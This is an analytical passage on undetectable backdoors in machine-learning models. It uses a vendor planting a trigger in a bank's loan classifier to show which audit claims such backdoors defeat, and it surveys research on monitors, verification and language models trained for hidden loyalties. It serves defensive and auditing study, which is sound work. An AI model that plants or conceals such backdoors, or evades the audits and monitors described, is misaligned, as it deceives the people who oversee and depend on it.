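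Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is faster than learning. The defender checks how deep in the tree the input ends up. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and inputs are uniform. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, so it ends at depth 20 or more at most about 0.1% of the time. If the trigger ends at depth $a$ in $h$ and $b$ in $\tilde h$, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs. An attacker who can make them disagree on only a fraction $\varepsilon<2^{-40}$ therefore needs $a+b>40$. Since $a$ is almost always below 20, $b$ must be above 20, and the defender rejects the input.

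### Where obfuscation defeats the defender

The same paper shows that no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This holds even when the attacker changes the label of only one input out of $2^n$.

In the proof, the honest circuit is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without its key. The backdoored circuit contains a "punctured" key, which lets it compute the right output on every input except $x^*$ and reveals nothing useful about the right output for $x^*$. The circuit stores the wrong bit for $x^*$ separately.

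An intermediate circuit has the punctured key and the correct bit. It computes the same function as the honest circuit, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in one bit, and a defender who has only the punctured key cannot tell which value is correct. An efficient defender therefore has at most a negligible advantage over guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial while $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-n}$.

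The honest model in this proof is itself obfuscated and its labels look random, so the theorem does not rule out defences for loan classification or other tasks with learnable patterns.

The positive results do not apply directly to Snoogle's business either. In the game, the trigger is a typical input that the attacker did not choose, so a classifier learned from typical inputs can predict its proper label. A signed application is not a typical draw from $\mathcal D$, so the learned classifier might be wrong about it for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The game also presents a trigger half the time. A real bank would see triggers far less often and would need a correspondingly lower rate of false alarms.

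Where the defence works, the backdoor is still undetectable from the model alone, because the defender also needs the suspect input. Once Snoogle uses the backdoor, though, a rejected application gives the bank evidence that it could not have got by studying the weights. The backdoor remains non-replicable, since recognising a trigger does not enable anyone to make another. It also persists in the model, but the bank can refuse to act on the model's answer.

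### The distance to large networks

Smoothing comes closest to practical use, because its robustness guarantee covers networks of any size with bounded outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which several image networks stayed accurate after smoothing. But the theorem guarantees accuracy only for uniformly distributed inputs and a smooth true function, and each answer requires hundreds or thousands of evaluations of the network. For a language model, it is also unclear what it would mean to add Gaussian noise to a prompt or average a thousand written replies.

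The oblivious mitigators require a known, simple input distribution and a true function close to a short formula. Nobody has shown that photographs or text meet similar conditions. If the true function were nearly linear, the bank would also have little need for a large network.

For the run-time game, the obstacle is the size of the class. If the VC dimension of a language model's architecture equalled its number of weights, say 7 billion, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $10^{-13}$ to keep the proof's bound on the defender's failure rate at 1%. Each vote would then require training on some 2 trillion labelled examples. No efficient learning algorithm with the required guarantee is known for such networks. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible even for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are far more limited than general circuits but still hard to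 learn under a standard assumption.

Kaneko's 2026 theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* does apply to large networks, but it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting or removing a backdoor. He also points out that the attacker in the obfuscation proof writes the function directly, which someone who only poisons training labels cannot do. Kaneko's defender needs labelled triggers, and a run-time detector could supply them even if it made some mistakes. By his analysis, random labelling errors at a rate $\eta$ below one half multiply the number of examples required by $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, so the defender would need four times as many examples if the detector mislabelled a quarter of them at random.

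## Which property defeats which audit claim

The mitigators protect the bank without determining whether Snoogle planted a backdoor. A regulator may want to know, so suppose the bank hires an auditor to certify the classifier. A certifier is an algorithm that examines a model and passes or fails it. It is therefore also a distinguisher, so undetectability limits what it can do.

### Sound certificates and useful ones

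Suppose an efficient certifier $C$ is sound, meaning that it never passes a model from Backdoor. If the backdoor is undetectable at the certifier's level of access, its pass rates on honest and backdoored models can differ only negligibly. For $h$ from Train and $\tilde h$ from Backdoor,

$$\Pr[C\text{ passes }h]\;\le\;\Pr[C\text{ passes }\tilde h]+\mathrm{negl}(n)=\mathrm{negl}(n).$$

A certifier that fails every model is sound, but any sound certifier must fail almost every model that Train produces. Allowing some errors helps little, because a certifier that passes 1% of backdoored models can pass only about 1% of honest ones.

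Suppose a training procedure produces only classifiers that have no adversarial examples within some distance. A sound robustness certifier must reject classifiers with an undetectable backdoor. Because these are indistinguishable from the honest classifiers, it must also reject nearly all the honest ones, even though they are all robust.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that this reasoning covers any future robust learning algorithm. This is true if the certifier can only query the model, because the signature backdoor works with every Train, provided the certified distance is large enough to fit a signature. But the claim is too broad if the certifier can read the weights, because white-box undetectable backdoors are known only for some training procedures.

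Conversely, if an efficient, sound certifier passes a noticeable share of Train's models, Train has no undetectable backdoor of the kind the certifier rules out. Some researchers train networks under limits on how far each layer can stretch distances, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that such limits mathematically certify robustness. For example, if the layers together stretch distances by a factor of at most 1 and an application scores 0.5 above the cut-off, no change shorter than 0.5 can turn the approval into a denial. An auditor can check these limits from the weights, so no backdoor for a Train that enforces them can reverse such a decision with a change that short and remain white-box undetectable.

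Such a certificate does not rule out the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which makes distant inputs produce nearly equal outputs. No sound certificate could rule out such pairs of inputs, because almost all honest networks of that type have them too.

### What a passed audit is worth

Suppose 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{backdoored}\mid\text{pass}]}{\Pr[\text{honest}\mid\text{pass}]}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{backdoored}]}{\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{honest}]}.$$

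If the backdoor is undetectable and honest models usually pass, the last fraction is almost exactly 1, so the probability of a backdoor after a passed audit is still 1%. Adding more scanners does not change this, because running ten efficient tests together still counts as a single efficient test.

A detectable backdoor may change the audit's pass rate only slightly. Suppose 1% of models are backdoored, and honest models pass 95% of the time while backdoored ones pass 85%. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is backdoored from 1% to 0.0085/0.949, or about 0.9%, and a failure raises it to about 2.9%. To lower the probability after a pass to 0.1%, the audit could pass at most about 9% of backdoored models while still passing 95% of honest ones.

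Scanners are still worth running if many attackers use crude methods. Suppose the 1% consists of 0.9% with crude backdoors and 0.1% with undetectable ones. If a scanner that catches every crude backdoor finds nothing, the probability that the model has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and no further efficient test can lower it noticeably.

The public may expect more of a passed audit than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar gap in finance, where people believe that a company audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors have a more modest mandate.

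### Eight claims

A property defeats a claim if the usual evidence for the claim would look the same if the model had a backdoor. The table lists eight claims that a vendor or auditor might make.

| Claim | What suffices to defeat it | Is that necessary? | What would still support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is as advertised | No backdoor property; undetectability preserves accuracy | Does not apply | Fresh test data, drawn after the vendor commits to a model |
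| Testing found no harmful input, so none exists | Unelicitability | No; a rare password defeats testing by queries | A proof over all inputs |
| Two models compute the same function | Unelicitability, with the first model as the reference | No; any rare difference defeats sampling | A proof over all inputs |
| The weights show no tampering | White-box undetectability | Yes, to defeat every efficient test; no, to defeat a particular scanner | A match with a trusted original |
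| Training followed the specification | White-box undetectability relative to the specified training | No; incomplete records are enough | A full replay with trusted randomness |
| Fine-tuning has cleaned the model | Behavioural persistence under that fine-tuning | Yes | A proof of removal, or retraining from scratch |
| Captured attack inputs let us block the rest | A trigger rule that nobody can efficiently learn from examples | Yes, to defeat every efficient filter | A filter that catches later attacks |
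| Only the planter can use the backdoor | Replicability, or a strength of one or less | No; a leaked key is enough | Proofs of unelicitability, non-replicability and strength, plus control of the key |

### Accuracy and testing

The accuracy claim can fail without any backdoor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies vendors who prove a model's accuracy cryptographically without revealing its weights. A vendor who knows the test data in advance can forge training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit but fails elsewhere. One model in the paper had over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

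Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable. The proofs were valid but covered only a fixed dataset. The remedy is to make the vendor commit to the model before the auditor draws the test data. A model that is right 30% of the time would then have about a six-in-a-million chance of getting all ten of ten fresh cases right.

Testing on fresh data cannot establish that no harmful input exists. If the bank tests 10,000 random applications and finds no harmful ones, it can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 0.03%. Snoogle's backdoored inputs can be far rarer than that and still be available to every customer who pays. A targeted search does better against many backdoors, but if a backdoor is unelicitable, no efficient search can find an input that triggers it, even with access to the weights.

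An attacker may not need cryptography to defeat testing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) examines language models trained to secretly favour a particular person or group, called the principal. Five black-box techniques detected none of these loyalties when the auditors did not know who the principal was, even if they knew what activated the behaviour. Each combination of model and technique had only 30 completions, so a zero for any one combination is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The result covers only these searches, whereas unelicitability would mean that no efficient search could succeed.

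### Two models that agree on every test

Suppose the bank already has a classifier $h$ that it trusts, and Snoogle converts $h$ to run on faster hardware. Snoogle returns $\tilde h$ and claims that $\tilde h(x)=h(x)$ for every application $x$.

With query access, the bank can run both models on the same applications and compare the answers. Agreement on 10,000 random applications shows only that disagreements are rare. The bank can also choose its queries, but the signature backdoor defeats any efficient strategy for finding a disagreement, because any input on which the models differ must contain a valid signature.

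To defeat this comparison, Snoogle needs to ensure that nobody can efficiently find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. Black-box undetectability alone doesn't guarantee this. It makes $\tilde h$ look like a typical output of Train, but two honest training runs can disagree on many ordinary applications.

With both sets of weights, the bank can follow gradients towards a difference or compare the networks layer by layer. The signature backdoor is unelicitable, so it still defeats the search for an input on which the models differ. But if the bank recognises the verifier and knows that its key is genuine, it can infer, even without an example, that validly signed inputs exist and that the models almost certainly differ on some of them.

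A simpler backdoor prevents even that inference. It uses the pseudorandom generator $G$ from the obfuscated construction, but it needs no obfuscation. Let the last digits of the application hold a possible seed $s$, let $w$ be the rest, and define

$$\tilde h_r(w,s)=\begin{cases}\text{approve} & \text{if } G(s)=r,\\ h(w,s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $r$ is a random string, almost certainly no seed produces it, and $\tilde h_r$ equals $h$ everywhere. If Snoogle picked a secret seed $s^*$ and set $r=G(s^*)$, the models differ on every application that contains $s^*$ and that $h$ denies. Telling the two cases apart would break the generator $G$. An auditor can therefore read every weight of both models, see the check and $r$, and still not know whether the models are equivalent.

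She can refuse the file because a loan classifier has no use for such a check. This rule is sensible, but it concerns the network's structure and doesn't show that the functions differ.

A correct proof over all inputs would settle the question. No property of a backdoor can defeat such a proof, because it also covers signed inputs and secret seeds. However, such a proof is hard to obtain. The auditor could evaluate both models on all of the about one billion 30-bit inputs, but not on all 24,576-bit images. No known method efficiently decides equivalence for every pair of networks.

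An honest supplier can help the auditor by listing the steps of the conversion. If it merged two linear layers $A$ and $B$, for example, the auditor can multiply the matrices and confirm that $B(Ax)=(BA)x$ for every $x$. She then checks each step instead of searching for differences, and refuses any conversion without such a list.

The proof must also describe the arithmetic the computer performs. Rounding can make $B(Ax)$ and $(BA)x$ differ slightly, so a realistic claim would allow a tolerance. If the scores differ by at most 0.001 on every input, only applications within 0.001 of the cut-off can change from denial to approval. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a benchmark of floating-point errors on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong, and a 2025 competition in which results varied with the hardware.

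Equivalence with $h$ does not make $\tilde h$ safe. If $h$ already had a backdoor or adversarial examples, a perfect copy has them too.

### Explanations tested on samples

Researchers who explain part of a network often also make an equivalence claim. Suppose an analyst says that one block of the loan classifier computes whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of their income. She replaces the block with that rule, runs 10,000 real applications, and gets the same decision as the original classifier on each one.

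The explanation might be right about ordinary applications but miss a signature verifier in the same block. The verifier accepts none of her samples, so removing it changes nothing she measures. Adding carefully chosen inputs doesn't help if the backdoor is unelicitable. To support the claim that the block does nothing else, she would have to account for all its weights, including those that had no effect on her data, or prove that the rule and the block agree on every possible input.

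Even an exact explanation of a model may not reveal a backdoor. An analyst can correctly describe the random-feature network as a layer of cosines followed by a weighted sum, and this description is true for every input and every weight. But it does not show that one secret vector reverses all the cosines at once, and finding that vector from the weights would require solving a hard lattice problem.

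### Clean weights and faithful training

White-box undetectability defeats any claim that an efficient inspection of the weights alone has ruled out tampering. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting government AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider black-box tests inadequate and say white-box methods can often find backdoors those tests miss. That fits the experiments on poisoned models but does not extend to white-box undetectable backdoors.

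They also recommend comparing a deployed model's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with that of an approved version. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run an audit inside protected hardware and attach the hash of the weights to the results, so users can verify that they are interacting with the model the auditor examined. Neither method shows that the approved model was clean, so a matching hash is evidence only that nobody tampered with the model afterward.

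The claim that training followed the specification requires evidence about the training process. Replaying the training steps is not enough if Snoogle chose the random numbers, as the random-feature backdoor shows.

Replaying everything takes a lot of compute, so some schemes check samples. *OVIG* (2026) describes the practical difficulties: different hardware rounds and orders calculations differently, and cryptographic proofs still require a lot of compute for large models. Under *SciCheck* (2026), a verifier re-runs randomly chosen segments of a training run. For the runs in the paper, the chance of catching someone who tampered with a single segment to plant a backdoor was only 1.5–12%.

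For example, if the verifier picks five of a run's 100 equal segments, tampering with one segment has a 5% chance of discovery, while tampering with 20 has a 68% chance. The method is therefore better at detecting a largely fabricated run than a brief intervention. The trainer must also commit to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise it can wait until the checks are over and tamper with what remains.

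Complete records would close these gaps. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving snapshots at each training step, but expect storage to become a bottleneck. For a model with 7 billion two-byte weights, 100,000 snapshots would take up 1.4 million gigabytes, before counting gradients or data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a project that aims to release a model's weights, data, recipe and full record of computations, so that anyone can verify every operation on every training example. Such a record would let many people share the work of checking, but they would still need to know where the initial random numbers came from.

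### Cleaning and blocking

A bank might fine-tune its classifier, test it again and conclude from the clean results that any backdoor is gone. If the backdoor was undetectable, the tests would have looked clean before the fine-tuning too, so the results do not show whether fine-tuning removed it. Whether the backdoor is gone depends on its behavioural persistence, which the bank cannot measure without the key or some backdoored inputs.

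The bank could plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model and see whether fine-tuning removes it. The result would be evidence about similar backdoors, but Snoogle may have used another kind. Treatments with a proof of removal don't have this weakness if their assumptions about the data hold.

After capturing some backdoored applications, the bank may hope to block the rest. Non-replicability does not prevent this, because a filter only has to recognise backdoored inputs, not create new ones. With the plain signature backdoor, the bank can recognise them using the verification key.

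The obfuscated backdoor can also be blocked, even though it hides the verifier, because every backdoored application contains the same secret seed $s^*$. A bank that compares two captured applications would see the same 128 bits in the same places and could reject any other application that contains them.

A backdoor can defeat this claim only if nobody can efficiently learn its trigger rule from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that attackers who control only the labels cannot create such a backdoor. The theorem also covers poisoning of preference data, the records of people's choices between answers that developers use to train language models.

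Blocking may also fail because the defender has too few examples. Ignoring constants, the paper's bounds imply that learning a rule from a class with a VC dimension of 100 to within 1% error takes roughly 10,000 to 50,000 labelled inputs in the worst case. With only two captured applications, a bank can find a repeated seed but not a subtle pattern.

### Who else can use it

A vendor might admit to a backdoor and defend it by arguing that nobody else can use it. This defense holds only if others cannot find backdoored inputs from the weights, learn from examples how to make them, or get equally good results by other means.

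The signature backdoor can fail the third condition, the statistically undetectable backdoor fails the second, and the random-feature backdoor fails both. Even if all three conditions hold, the claim is only that no one without the key can use the backdoor. The planter could still share the key or lose it.

### Restricting what counts as honest training

The main objection to these negative results is that they concern particular training procedures and assume a planter who exploits them optimally. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the 2022 white-box constructions need weights drawn from a known random distribution. Later constructions need obfuscated honest models, a frozen random first layer or added noise. An auditor can refuse all of these, supply the randomness herself and demand training records.

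If the auditor's rules exclude everything a known white-box construction needs, that construction's theorem no longer applies. But the rules do not prove that the procedures they still allow are safe. For ordinary training of a large transformer, no one has proved that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists, and there is no efficient certifier that rules one out. The auditor would be relying on the absence of a known attack, as security engineers often do.

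The objection that real attackers are less capable than the theorems allow also has some merit. Many would probably poison data, which can leave traces that existing scanners find. This supports a lower estimate of how common undetectable backdoors are, but it does not make a passed scan better evidence that a model is free of them.

An auditor who can only query the model gains little from any of this. She cannot check its architecture or weights, and the signature backdoor works with any training procedure. She needs either more access or trustworthy evidence from someone who has it.

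### How auditing research uses the results

Recent papers that cite the undetectability theorems mostly use them as a reason to ask a different question. *ServeGuard* (2026) cites them to motivate a move from detection to defence relative to a publicly declared monitor. It argues that limits on the size, rank or sparsity of a model's weights would not rule out a hidden payload, so a certificate has to concern what that monitor can observe.

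*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers attackers who smuggle a model's weights out through its answers. It cites the 2022 backdoors to justify assuming that attackers cannot choose the random seeds, and it also assumes that they cannot retry without limit until a useful draw appears. These assumptions are reasonable, but the verification is reliable only if someone enforces them.

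*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares its own hidden triggers with the 2022 constructions, which it wrongly describes as using pseudorandom functions. It argues that white-box probes bypass the barrier to black-box detection, and that the remaining difficulty is the probe's quality:

$$\gamma=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1.$$

If the probe's task is to say whether a model has a backdoor, $\gamma$ is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. This difference is the probe's advantage as a distinguisher, which white-box undetectability makes negligible. Reading the weights therefore bypasses the barrier only for backdoors that leave an efficiently detectable trace in them.

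Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well auditors perform with different amounts of access, data and compute. Data and compute mattered more than access to a classifier's inner layers for estimating its fairness, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query. They suggest that an auditor who cannot get one resource may be able to compensate with another.

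Undetectability limits such trades. If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, an auditor examining a single model would do no better than chance at any level of access, with any polynomial amount of data and compute. If it is only black-box undetectable, more queries would not replace access to the weights, but the weights alone might be enough to detect it. In the experiments, the auditor's probes also learned from labelled examples, which a bank looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

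Most outside evaluators of leading AI models had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Sometimes they have less access than that. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers had six days to answer seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.
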